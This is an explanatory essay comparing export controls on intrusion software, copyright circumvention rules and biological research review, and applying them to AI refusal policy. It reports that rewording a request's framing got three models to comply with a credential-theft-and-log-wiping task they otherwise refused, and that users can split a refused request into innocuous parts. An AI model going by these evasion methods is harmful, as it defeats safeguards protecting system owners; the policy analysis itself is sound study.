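# How law and science policy separated legitimate from harmful security knowledge, and what AI refusal rules can take from them

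## Three sets of rules for knowledge that can protect or harm

Much technical knowledge is dual use, which means that the same knowledge can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Governments have regulated such knowledge for decades through export licences, copyright law and conditions on research funding. Companies that build AI systems now face a similar problem, because their systems answer technical questions and have to decline some of them. A company's refusal policy is the set of written rules, and the training and filters that apply them, that determines which requests the system declines.

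Ordinary requests for security knowledge can have the same wording and the same correct answer whether their purpose is legitimate or harmful. One user uploads a piece of firmware, the software that a manufacturer builds into a device such as a router or a medical pump, and asks an AI system to explain what it does. Another user supplies a range of network addresses and asks which machines in it are reachable. The firmware may come from a pump that a hospital engineer has to keep running after its maker went out of business, or from a model of security camera that a burglar wants to switch off. The addresses may belong to the user's employer or to a stranger.

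### What the two requests involve

The firmware request involves reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program or device functions without its source code or design documents. Manufacturers usually ship only the machine instructions and withhold the human-readable source. An analyst translates the instructions into more readable code, runs the program step by step in a debugger, and watches what it reads, stores and sends. People do this to repair old equipment, make one product work with another, find out what a suspicious program does, and look for flaws.

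The request about addresses is for network scanning, which means sending probes to computers to learn which are reachable and what services they run. Every machine on a network has a numerical address, and each service on it, such as a web server or a remote login, waits for connections at a numbered port. A scanner tries the addresses and ports in turn and records which ones reply. An administrator needs that list to know what there is to protect, and an intruder needs it to choose a target.

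Either activity can turn up a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that could let someone break its security. A factory password that a camera's owner cannot change is one example. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, such as a script that logs in to the camera with that password. Defenders write exploits too, often to prove to a sceptical manufacturer that a flaw is real.

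*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) grades requests using a series of examples that show how quickly one kind turns into another. A user asks a model to check a private codebase for syntax errors, then to check the same code for common security vulnerabilities, then to write an exploit for whatever it finds, and finally to search the internet for targets and run the exploit against them. The requests to find vulnerabilities and to write an exploit could each come from the company's own staff or from someone who has stolen the code. Only the last request, to attack machines the user has not yet identified, is one that a defender would have little plausible reason to make.

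Authorization, meaning permission from a system's owner or operator to test or access it, matters separately from motive. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 essay from Irregular, an AI security company where most of Linder's co-authors work, simplifies a little too much by treating the user's intention as the only difference between good and bad uses of common security tools. A well-meaning amateur who scans a hospital's network can still knock fragile equipment offline, and the hospital never agreed to take that risk. A short request typically gives no evidence of either motive or authorization.

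### The three regimes

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among states to control exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods. It began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western countries coordinated their export controls. In 2013, its members added surveillance tools that break into a person's device to the control lists. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) recounts that Britain and France negotiated the addition of "intrusion software" after the Arab Spring showed repressive governments using Western surveillance products against dissidents. The term roughly means software that slips past a device's defences to take data or change how a program runs.

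In 1998, the US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to protect films, music and software from digital copying. The act bans circumvention, which means bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Firmware is a copyrighted work, and manufacturers often encrypt or lock it, so the ban also applied to people who take devices apart to find flaws.

American review of dangerous biological research grew out of a dispute over two federally funded projects on H5N1 bird flu in 2011. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the government paused funding for some work of this kind in 2014 and issued guidance for reviewing it in 2017. The current rules are in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced the policies of 2012,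 2014, 2017 and 2024.

Each Wassenaar state runs its own licensing system, so the export column below gives American authorities and penalties.

| | Export controls | Ban on circumvention | Review of biological research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it regulates | Sending listed goods, software and technology abroad | Bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and supplying tools for it | Research that could make biological agents more dangerous, and some research abroad |
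| Whom it binds | Exporters | Anyone under US law, apart from authorized government work | Researchers and institutions with federal life-science money, and the agencies that fund them |
| Who decides | The Commerce Department, with other agencies | The Librarian of Congress for general exemptions, courts for individual cases | Researcher and institution first, then a review body advises the funding agency |
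| When | Before the export | Exemptions every three years; individual conduct after the act | Before funding, then throughout the project |
| Penalty | Up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation; loss of export privileges | $200 to $2,500 per act in a civil suit; up to $500,000 and 5 years for a first willful offence for gain | Loss of federal funds; up to 5 years' ineligibility |

Hinck stresses that an export control is a licence requirement. Many exports go ahead once the exporter has applied. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* lists 42 participating states, including Russia and Ukraine. They agree on the control lists by consensus, but each government decides under its own law whether to allow a given shipment. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes that decision. Besides the criminal maximum, BIS's *Penalties* lists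 an administrative fine of up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, as of January 2025.

Copyright law lets researchers proceed without applying for permission. Under the statute, which appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, the Librarian of Congress decides every three years which classes of works to exempt, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. A researcher then judges whether the planned work fits an exemption and, if it does, goes ahead. If the copyright owner disagrees, a court settles the matter afterwards. The court may triple the damages for a repeat violation within three years of a judgment, or cancel them if the violator had no reason to know that the act was unlawful.

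The biology policy combines self-assessment with outside review. Researchers applying for federal money must attest in writing whether their project could make a biological agent more dangerous in one of several listed ways. If it could, they and a committee at their institution weigh its risks and benefits, and an independent body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation. Researchers whose work unexpectedly becomes prohibited during a project must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Much of this process is new, and the policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main federal funder of medical research, keeps projects already flagged as potentially dangerous paused until the agency has set its own requirements.

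The three regimes regulate knowledge through borders, copyright and grants, which the government already controlled. This leaves gaps that have little to do with how dangerous the knowledge is. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, where rules that depend on federal funding may not apply. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, notes that the 2026 policy still covers only federally supported work, although a government working group is to consider private research. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers has broader control in one respect, because every request passes through those servers,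 regardless of who sent it or who funded the work.

### How an AI system comes to refuse

According to Linder and colleagues, a company that trains a model to refuse or flag harmful requests usually starts by writing a detailed policy. People and AI models then produce example requests and responses that follow the policy, and the company trains its model on those examples. Many companies also add separate filters, often smaller models called classifiers, which screen requests for forbidden material and can block an exchange even when the main model would have answered.

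Training makes a model more likely to refuse requests that resemble the examples it was taught to refuse. The model does not look up a rule and apply it, as an official would, so it can respond to a resemblance in wording rather than in what the request asks for. Linder and colleagues give two requests that differ only in their introductory words. Both ask the model to use supplied credentials to search a company's cloud storage for files that seem to contain passwords or keys, download them, and wipe the logs. Three leading models refused one version and complied with the other. One pair cannot show how often this happens, but here the models were reacting to the framing, because the technical substance of the request was the same.

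A company also has options between answering and refusing. Irregular lists some, such as answering while monitoring the user, or answering only after some verification of the user's identity. Several companies now offer verified access, which applies looser refusal rules to users whose identity and work they have checked. For everyone else, companies decide mainly from the conversation.

### The model and the licensing officer

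The export licensing officer has the most similar job, also deciding in advance whether someone may have something that could do harm. The officer has far more information to work with. An application names the exporter, the item and the recipient. According to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of American technology exporters by the think tank CSIS, other agencies that receive an application have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee and, if necessary, to a second one. The official count of processing time can pause while the government waits for an applicant to answer a question.

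BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, covering every kind of controlled item, and took 62 days on average. Exporters in the CSIS survey reported much longer waits, though the sample leaned towards the semiconductor trade.

An AI system has only seconds to answer. A popular one receives more requests every minute than BIS receives applications in a year, so people can read only a tiny share of them before the answers go out. The user may have given only an email address. The system can ask what the firmware is for, but the reply is just more text from the same unknown person. The system also can't hold a request until the facts arrive, as an unsure officer can with a file, because a user who gets no answer within a minute has in effect been turned down.

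The model does have some advantages over an officer. It can examine the actual firmware, while an officer may have only a description of the product. It can also answer part of a question and leave out the rest. Irregular adds that a request for advanced exploitation techniques means something different from a newcomer than from someone with a long record of defensive work. The user's history helps only if the provider keeps it and lets the system use it.

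### Four questions for every criterion

A criterion is a stated test that a rule uses to decide whether a case is permitted or forbidden. Export officials, courts and review boards have tried many criteria, and one that works well for a court may be useless for an AI system. Whether a criterion can carry over depends on whether the system can tell from the request that it is met, whether anyone can verify this, how easily a user can fake it, and how much it burdens legitimate users.

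Visibility comes first because a model cannot apply a test to facts it does not have. It can work out at least part of what a piece of code does by reading it, but not who owns the device. Other facts do not exist yet when the model has to answer. For example, an American court deciding whether an act of security testing was lawful considers how the tester used the resulting information, but at the time of the request the test has not yet produced any.

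A rule that relies on what users say needs some way to confirm it, because users can lie. The biology policy relies heavily on researchers' own statements, but the independent review body may audit up to 25% of the attestations in which researchers declare that their work raises no concern. An AI provider could check a user's employer or professional credentials in advance, but it is much harder to check during a conversation that the user has permission to scan a particular range of addresses.

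Even an unchecked statement has some credibility if lying can bring a serious penalty. An exporter convicted of making false statements to the government can lose export privileges for up to ten years, according to BIS. A user who falsely tells a chatbot that they own a network usually risks no more than a closed account. Users can also disguise the content of a request, not just their motive. Irregular observes that a port scanner is a script that counts through a list plus some code that connects to a port, so someone who expects a refusal can ask for the two parts separately.

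Most requests come from legitimate users, so a rule that stops an attacker may also stop a great many of them. Linder and colleagues argue that the benefits to defenders add up across a large population, while the worst harm comes from a small number of capable attackers who can often find or build their own tools. If so, a strict rule may do least to stop the most dangerous attackers, while blocking people like the hospital engineer with the old pump, who may have no one else to ask.

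## Defining the danger by what software does

A rule can classify software solely by what it does. The Wassenaar states took this approach in their 2013 controls on surveillance tools. An exporter would need a licence for any product with certain functions, whatever the reason for selling it.

After the Arab Spring, the archives of fallen governments revealed which North American and European companies had supplied those governments' security services with surveillance tools (Maurer 2016, *Internet Freedom and Export Controls*). The French company Amesys, for example, had sold Libya a system for monitoring the country's internet traffic. Other companies sold programs that secretly took over one person's phone or laptop. Privacy International, a British campaign group that supported the new controls, cites leaked documents in which Italy's Hacking Team listed customers in some 45 countries,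 including Sudan and Ethiopia.

Existing export rules missed some of these products. France therefore proposed a control on systems that monitor whole networks, and Britain proposed one on programs that break into devices. The French entry covers few products because it applies only to those that perform every function on a long list, including mapping a person's relationships. Most of the later dispute was about the broader British entry.

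### The 2013 definition

The British entry relies on a definition of "intrusion software" with two conditions, both of which a program must meet. The first is that its developer specially designed or modified it to escape detection by a monitoring tool, such as an antivirus program or firewall, or to defeat a protective countermeasure. Protective countermeasures are techniques that help a computer run code safely, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a limited part of the system, and address space layout randomization, which shuffles the locations of code in memory so that an attacker can't predict them.

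Second, the program must extract data, change data, or alter another program's standard execution path so that that program runs instructions from outside. The standard execution path is the sequence of instructions a program normally follows. For example, an attacker can alter it by sending a document viewer a malformed file that makes the viewer run the attacker's commands.

The notes to the definition exclude several kinds of product:

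- debuggers, reverse engineering tools and hypervisors (programs that run virtual computers inside a real one)
- digital rights management software, which enforces copy protection
- software that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover their devices

Without the exclusion, the definition would cover debuggers, because they interrupt a running program and divert it to the analyst's commands. The list keeps the hospital engineer's main tools for examining the old pump outside the definition.

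The words "specially designed" narrow the definition further. Anderson explains in *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies* that an item's development must have given it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the listed function. A program that merely happens to be useful for breaking into a computer is less likely to qualify.

### What needed a licence

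The Wassenaar states defined intrusion software but did not control the software itself. The licence requirement applied to systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and to technology for developing it. In export law, "technology" means information, including technical documents and personal instruction.

Kevin Wolf, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, gave one reason for this indirect approach in his 2016 testimony, *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*. Otherwise, anyone with an infected computer could have unwittingly exported malware by forwarding an email to another country. Another reason, according to Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, is that researchers and antivirus companies need to send each other samples of malware.

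Anderson shows how the scheme applies to FinFisher, a surveillance suite that its maker sold to governments. FinSpy, the program installed on the target's phone, is intrusion software and needs no licence. The scheme does require a licence for the console that officials use to operate FinSpy, the servers that collect its data, and the product that builds fake web pages to trick the target into installing it. The entries exempted published information and software on general sale. A later section discusses this exemption.

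### The argument for a functional test

Privacy International notes that an item belongs on an export control list only if governments can specify it clearly and objectively. An exporter and a customs officer who examine the same product have to reach the same answer. An engineer can find out what the product does by running it, but can't learn the seller's motives that way.

The next premise is that surveillance products depend on an unusual combination of functions. Anderson, who makes the most detailed case for the controls, examined the brochures and manuals of FinFisher and Hacking Team. The companies' products have to take data from a device without being detected by its owner or by antivirus companies. Hacking Team advertised that antivirus software could not detect its product. A vendor that removed the stealth to avoid the licence requirement would have removed most of the product's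 value to customers.

On this argument, legitimate products rarely need the same combination of functions. A company that tracks its own laptops has no reason to hide the tracking software from its antivirus program. Where a legitimate product does combine these functions, as a debugger does, the definition can exclude it by name.

Government surveillance suites need servers, consoles and continuing vendor support, while researchers can work with malware samples and publicly available tools. If so, controls on the supporting systems will mostly affect surveillance vendors. A functional definition should also last longer than a list of named products, because vendors can quickly rename products. Maurer points out that broad wording can cover future technology but requires more trust in the government that applies it.

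Critics mainly disputed the claims about legitimate users. They argued that defensive products often need the listed functions and that researchers can't work without the tools and information the controls covered.

### Hard cases

Automatic updaters were an early worry. Just Security's *Changes to Export Control Arrangement Apply to Computer Exploits and More* observed that some useful programs avoid security features to install software without the user's involvement. BIS later answered that an updater may have to interact with a computer's protections but does not defeat them. This seems right for a company that updates its own product. Bratus (2015), a public comment by a Dartmouth College computer scientist, raises the harder case of old industrial software that its maker no longer supports. Someone else's update has to get past the program's tamper checks and then divert the program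 to new instructions, which on Bratus's reading meets both halves of the definition. An outside repair to the orphaned hospital pump's firmware could meet the definition too.

Security products that hook into other programs are more contested. Hooking means intercepting a program at a chosen point and making it run additional code. In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security Research ... At Risk* (2014), Bratus, Capelis and colleagues give the example of BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, which installed itself by diverting the operating system's execution path. Anderson lists BlackICE as outside the definition, which seems the more natural reading because diverting Windows meets only the second half. But a similar product for a modern phone might also have to break out of its sandbox, and then it would meet both halves.

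BIS mistakenly offered the reassurance that the definition of intrusion software explicitly excluded antivirus programs because they are monitoring tools. The list of exclusions does not include them, and the notes mention them only as an example of what intrusion software evades.

Penetration testing caused fewer arguments over interpretation, because BIS agreed that the controls covered some of the tools. *Intrusion Software and the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Langevin 2016) describes it as using hacking tools on one's own network to find weaknesses before an attacker does. A realistic test needs software that evades detection and takes control of machines, as an attacker's would. Anderson considers Metasploit, a widely used framework for such tests, exempt because anyone can obtain it. A commercial framework with the same functions could need a licence if its maker sold it only to selected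 customers, even if the maker did this to keep it from criminals.

A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product may want to send the company an unpublished exploit to prove it. According to BIS, neither the exploit nor a description of the vulnerability would need a licence, but accompanying information on how to develop such an exploit might, unless the parties meant to publish it. Bratus objects that this is the information the manufacturer needs most. Without it, a company often blocks only the exploit it was sent and leaves the underlying flaw in place. Publishing the information to avoid the licence requirement may also be unwise if the product runs a power station and the company can't repair it quickly.

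### The American proposal of 2015

BIS normally writes Wassenaar changes directly into American regulations. This time, officials feared that the technology entry would harm defensive work, so in May 2015 they published a draft and asked for comments.

The draft, published in the Federal Register as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. BIS would look favourably on exports to American companies' offices in most countries, to their commercial partners in countries on a favoured list, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would decide other cases individually, partly on human rights grounds. The draft also withdrew the usual exemption for mass-market software.

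BIS would by default refuse a licence for any product that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit alters a system to hide software running on it, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the targeted product's maker does not yet know about. Maurer notes that this policy went beyond the 2013 Wassenaar text. Bratus argues that neither term separates offensive products from defensive ones, because antivirus companies have used rootkit techniques themselves and any newly discovered flaw is a zero-day to someone.

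Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States counts as an export, known as a deemed export. Bratus supervised many foreign graduate students. Much of the group's work relied on confidential information from manufacturers, which the exemption for published research would not have covered.

The draft made no exception for transfers within a company either. Bratus's comment quotes an example from Iván Arce, a co-founder of Core Security Technologies. In it, an American company's foreign subsidiary wants to check 3,000 devices for a newly disclosed flaw, using a testing tool that headquarters has already bought. The subsidiary would have to wait, perhaps for several weeks, for an export licence, while attackers could use the flaw. BIS expected to reduce such effects by issuing broad licences to certain kinds of users.

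The bureau received 264 comments, and Wolf described virtually all of them as negative. Some commenters argued that the definition would cover tools for recovering infected computers. Others objected to the licensing burden on authorized testing. A third group worried that the rule would hinder research, because companies often have to discuss exactly how a flaw works with a stranger who has just discovered it. There was already some evidence that compliance was expensive. *Pardon the “Intrusion”* (2015), a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that Hewlett-Packard spent over $1 million on legal fees trying to comply with Japan's version of the controls before it withdrew from a hacking competition.

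Commerce officials announced in late July 2015 that they would rewrite the draft. At a congressional hearing the following January, Wolf confirmed that the government would not adopt it as written. In March 2016, the United States proposed that Wassenaar drop the control on technology for developing intrusion software. The other members did not agree to that change at their meeting that year. The *Langevin Statement on Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Session*, from Congressman Jim Langevin's office, expresses disappointment at that outcome. In 2017, however, the members added exemptions.

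A State Department official points out in the House Oversight Committee's hearing transcript, *Wassenaar* (2016), that most other members had applied the control for over a year "without apparent controversy". The American reaction therefore does not show that the definition failed everywhere. Some of the anger was probably about BIS's own additions, especially the presumption against zero-day capabilities and the loss of the mass-market exemption.

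However, the lack of controversy abroad is weak evidence that the controls worked. Maurer quotes a Symantec executive's testimony that Italy gave Hacking Team a blanket licence to export its products worldwide. The definition covered the kind of company it was written for, but the licensing authority let the exports proceed. The 2013 changes did have at least one effect in the intended direction. VUPEN, a French company that sold exploits, responded by announcing that it would supply only approved government agencies in approved countries.

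### Why better wording could not fully solve the problem

Bratus and colleagues argue that the definition treats hooking, a technique, as if it were one of its uses. Programmers use hooking to debug and monitor software and to repair programs that have no update mechanism, while malware authors use it to insert their own code. Microsoft's Detours library makes hooking easier for both groups.

The same is true of defeating protections. Both an attacker and an engineer who has to repair a server without switching it off may need to find code that layout randomization has moved in memory. A researcher who wants to prove that a flaw is real often makes the vulnerable program open the Windows calculator. This harms nobody, but it makes the program run instructions from outside, which fits the second half of the definition.

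Exclusions are of limited help because they name finished products, while engineers build and share components. For example, the module that lets a debugger interrupt a program is useful on its own. Bratus and colleagues suggest a reasonable judge might decide that this module, without the debugger's graphical interface, is not a debugger and so is not exempt.

The definition also left out some dangerous software. BIS said the definition did not cover malware designed only to destroy data or systems. Anderson notes that the exemption for openly sold software also applied to BlackShades, a $40 spying program, although attackers with links to governments had used it against dissidents. Anderson accepts this gap because the controls were never meant to cover every threat, and points to wiretapping laws as another way to pursue sellers of such software.

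One of the two main proposals for narrowing the controls came from Bratus and colleagues, who would regulate "exfiltration software", which sends out data it did not create, without informed permission from the data's creator or from a user or administrator of the computer. This definition is much closer to surveillance, and it would exclude most firewalls, updaters and calculator demonstrations. But the test no longer depends only on what the software does. A penetration tester and a spy could use identical code to copy a file from the same computer, and the difference would be whether the administrator had agreed.

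Privacy International wanted to keep the controls but have the rule itself protect research, because it did not consider BIS's published answers authoritative. The rule would expressly exclude exploits, vulnerability research, commercial penetration-testing tools and training. For everything else, an exporter would need a licence only if it knew that a government might use the product to monitor devices for intelligence or law enforcement. Privacy International admitted that this would be hard to enforce, but thought it workable because most surveillance vendors openly sell only to governments. This proposal also relies on facts that are not in the software, namely who the buyer is and what the seller knows.

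### Could an AI system apply this test?

Function is often the clearest part of a request to an AI system. If a user asks for a program that hides from antivirus software, copies the messages on a phone and sends them to a remote server, the request itself describes the function. A request for only a hook is much harder to judge, because the same hook could go into a debugger or spyware. An AI system also can't reliably determine whether code is "specially designed" for intrusion, since that depends partly on the developer's purpose.

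A program's function is also relatively easy to check. A model can read code that the user supplies, and a provider could run it in an isolated environment and watch what it does. Neither check relies on the user's honesty. Both checks are less informative when the user supplies only a fragment or asks the model to write new code.

Lying about motive gains the user little under this test, because it does not change what the program does. Splitting the program across requests works better, as it does for the port scanner requested in two parts, because a hook, a file search and an upload each have ordinary uses. The Wassenaar distinction between intrusion software and the technology for developing it would not help much here, because an AI system usually supplies code and explains it in the same answer.

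How much a rule hinders legitimate users depends on how much of a program's function it takes into account. A rule against any code that alters another program's execution would block debugging, repairs and much antivirus development. A narrower rule against complete programs that secretly copy a person's messages would affect far fewer people, mainly testers who simulate such attacks and researchers who study them. AI companies that base their rules on the content of a request must also decide how broadly to draw the category. For the many techniques that attackers and defenders share, the model would need another fact, such as whether the device's owner has agreed.

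## Exempting protective activities and examining the recipient

In December 2017, the Wassenaar members amended the entries that American researchers and companies had objected to. The amendments kept the 2013 definition of intrusion software but changed when an exporter needs a licence. Some of the new conditions depend on facts that nobody can learn by examining the software, such as who will receive information and how they will use it.

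### The 2017 amendments

One amendment narrowed the entries on supporting tools, which now refer to the "command and control" of intrusion software rather than to operating or communicating with it. Security companies wanted the entries aimed more precisely at tools suited to malicious use, according to *Information Security Controls* (2021), the Federal Register notice that later brought the changes into American law.

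A more important amendment exempts two activities from the controls on technology, which in export law means information. "Vulnerability disclosure" means identifying a flaw and reporting it to the people or organizations responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. "Cyber incident response" means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with those responsible for dealing with it. Both definitions require a suitable recipient as well as a protective activity, and people who only coordinate the repair qualify as recipients.

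The exemption in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022) lifts the controls on information for developing intrusion software and on information about the systems that deliver and command it. The systems themselves remain controlled. Defenders dismantling a botnet, a network of infected computers under an attacker's command, may want to send colleagues abroad both the attacker's control program and a description of it. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who took part in the negotiations, gives such exchanges as a reason for the reform in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, but the exemption covers only the description.

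The members also excluded software that only delivers updates. The owner or administrator of the receiving system must authorize the update, and the updated program must not itself be intrusion software or a tool for controlling it. The wording does not require the original manufacturer to supply the update, so an outside engineer's tool for repairing the orphaned hospital pump could qualify if the hospital agrees to the repair.

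Under the 2013 text, a confidential document explaining how to exploit the pump had the same status whoever received it. Since 2017, an exporter has needed no licence under this control to send it to the pump's maker so the flaw can be fixed, but may need one to send it to a company that trades in exploits. A customs officer can't tell the two cases apart by reading the document. The members gave up some of the objectivity of a functional test so that warning a manufacturer would no longer be treated the same as selling to a spy agency.

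The exemption is narrow, though. Hinck pointed out that it left the broad definition of intrusion software intact and did little for legitimate security tools used for anything other than disclosure or incident response. Penetration-testing software sold to many kinds of customers is an example.

### The American exception

The United States took longer to act. *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* (Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin, 2019) notes that BIS left out the intrusion software entries when it adopted the rest of the 2017 Wassenaar list in October 2018. BIS published an interim rule in October 2021. According to Mayer Brown's *BIS Revises Export Controls On Cybersecurity Items Used For Malicious Cyber Activity* (2022), the rule took effect on 7 March 2022 and BIS revised it that May.

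The rule requires a licence but exempts most exports through License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). An exporter can send the item without applying for permission if the destination, recipient and expected use meet ACE's conditions.

American export law sorts countries into groups. ACE is never available for the embargoed countries in Group E. Group D covers other concerns: national security (D:1), nuclear, chemical, biological and missile proliferation (D:2 to D:4), and arms embargoes (D:5). China is in both D:1 and D:5. Private recipients outside D:1 and D:5 can generally receive the controlled tools and information under ACE, but governments of any Group D country generally can't. Israel is in D:2 to D:4, so an ordinary Israeli company qualifies but most Israeli government bodies don't. ACE allows limited exports to police and national incident response teams in Israel,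 Cyprus and Taiwan.

Private recipients in D:1 or D:5 qualify if the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. This time the exemption extends to software and equipment, which fills the gap in the botnet case for private defenders. Some recipients also qualify whatever protective work they are doing:

- subsidiaries of American companies
- banks, other financial companies and insurers
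- civil health and medical institutions

The definition of a "government end user" covers much more than ministries and armies. The current text, eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, includes government research institutes, anyone acting on a government's behalf, and utilities and transport companies in which a government holds at least 25% of the voting shares. The definition excludes the favoured recipients, so a state hospital in China can receive an intrusion testing tool under ACE, but a state-owned airport there can't.

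These conditions address some of the complaints about the 2015 draft. The American company that wanted its foreign subsidiary to check 3,000 devices for a new flaw would no longer have to wait for a licence. A Chinese graduate student in an American laboratory can usually see controlled information, because the restriction on private recipients in D:1 and D:5 does not apply to deemed exports. That exception would not cover a student acting for the Chinese government.

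Even a favoured recipient does not qualify if the exporter "knows" or has "reason to know" that someone will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems "without authorization by the owner, operator, or administrator of the information system". Such use includes reading, altering or blocking data without permission. The export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that such use is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness from conscious disregard or deliberate avoidance of facts, so an exporter can't escape the condition by declining to ask an obvious question.

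Several companies asked BIS what "reason to know" would mean in the security business. Mayer Brown reports that BIS declined to write guidance for the sector and referred them to its general advice on knowing one's customer. BIS also extended the "reason to know" condition to encrypted penetration-testing tools, which come under older encryption controls. Without the change, an exporter might have avoided the condition by choosing the encrypted version of a product.

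If an export fails the condition, the exporter has to apply for a licence, which the government may still grant. The text makes no exception for police who hack a suspect's phone under a warrant, because the phone's owner has not agreed. An official, rather than the seller, decides that case.

### One vulnerability report, several recipients

Suppose an American researcher finds a flaw in a foreign company's product and writes a report containing a description of the flaw, a working exploit, and a confidential explanation of how to develop exploits of this kind. The description and the exploit need no licence, whoever receives them, as under the 2015 draft. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) warn that separate rules may cover military exploits. The explanation is controlled technology unless an exemption applies.

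| Who receives the explanation | Recipient in France | Recipient in China |
|---|---|---|
| Software maker that will fix the flaw | No licence | No licence |
| Private researcher with no role in the repair | No licence, under ACE | Licence |
| Government agency responsible for the repair | No licence | No licence |
| Intelligence agency that plans to exploit the flaw | Licence, if the sender has reason to know the plan | Licence |

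Sharing the information with the software maker is vulnerability disclosure, so the control doesn't cover it. The private researcher isn't responsible for the repair, so the exporter has to rely on ACE, which is available for France but not for an ordinary recipient in China. The exporter wouldn't need ACE if the Chinese researcher were coordinating the repair, for example as the organizer of a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws.

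BIS's guidance on the government agency is confusing. BIS states flatly in its FAQs that exports to Group D governments need a licence even for vulnerability disclosure, but explains in the Federal Register notice that the exemption for technology applies to every type of recipient. Both statements can be true if the FAQs refer only to items that remain controlled, such as a program for commanding intrusion software. A researcher would then need a licence to send the agency the program, but not the explanation. A researcher without a lawyer might well read only the FAQs and decide not to send anything.

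The example also shows a limit of examining recipients, since nobody checks who receives an item that is not controlled. Under these controls, the researcher needs a licence to send a hostile intelligence agency an explanation of how to write an exploit, but not to send the finished exploit, which is not controlled.

Teaching is harder to classify than a single report. In another of the FAQs' examples, an American professional trains the security staff of a partner company in a D:1 country. ACE covers the staff, whose job is to respond to incidents. If the partner also invites a few government officials and some of their consultants to the session, the trainer needs a licence. For training generally, BIS tells exporters to consider who is attending, why, what they will receive and what they will do with it.

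### The European test of repression

The European Union incorporated the 2013 Wassenaar controls at the end of 2014. In September 2021, its revised dual-use regulation (2021/821) added a control on "cyber-surveillance items" that are not on the EU's control list. Cyber-surveillance items are products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through information or telecommunication systems.

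An exporter of such a product needs a licence if a national authority has warned that a buyer may intend to use it for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter whose own checks reveal an intended use of this kind must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Member states can extend the duty to exporters who only have grounds for suspicion.

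The American knowledge condition depends on whether whoever runs the system has given permission, while the European control depends on what the buyer may do to people. If a security ministry has its national telephone company install a monitoring system, the network's operator has authorized it, so the American condition may not apply even if the ministry wants to find dissidents. An American exporter might still need a licence because the buyer is a government. Under the European control, the risk to the dissidents is the reason for requiring one. The opposite case is a criminal who wants to steal from a bank, where the access is clearly unauthorized but there is no obvious repression.

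Predicting repression requires knowledge of the buyer's country, including its police and courts. A government can get this from embassies and intelligence services, but a small exporter may have little more than press reports and the customer's assurances.

### What the controls have achieved

Hinck wrote in 2018 that revelations of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators had continued after the EU adopted the controls. The controls may still have prevented some sales, since refused licences and abandoned sales are rarely reported. But listing the tools wasn't enough to end the spyware trade, as Italy's blanket licence for Hacking Team had already suggested.

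Enforcement has been slow. In May 2023, years after the alleged sale, Munich prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher companies with selling surveillance software to Turkey's intelligence service without an export licence. The United States has also acted against named companies. In November 2021, it put the Israeli spyware makers NSO Group and Candiru on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. Listing can cut off a company's American supplies, but it doesn't give BIS general control over the company's sales from Israel.

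There is also little direct evidence that the controls discouraged research. Hewlett-Packard's withdrawal from a hacking competition is a documented case, but most reported harms are predictions. Moussouris argues in The Hill that export paperwork could have delayed the response to WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in 2017, but identifies no response that it did delay. Commenters described researchers who were unable to warn foreign manufacturers, but Lichtenbaum and colleagues call these accounts hypothetical. Grooten (2017), in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, worried that the old wording would burden individuals and small companies. That is plausible, and such people may give up without leaving a record.

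Comments fell from 264 on the 2015 draft to 12 on the 2021 rule. The exemptions probably removed the worst problems, although some critics may have lost interest. A commenter on the 2021 rule still warned that checking researchers for government connections would "chill cross-border collaboration". BIS replied that the requirement was limited and that, without it, governments could obtain the tools through intermediaries.

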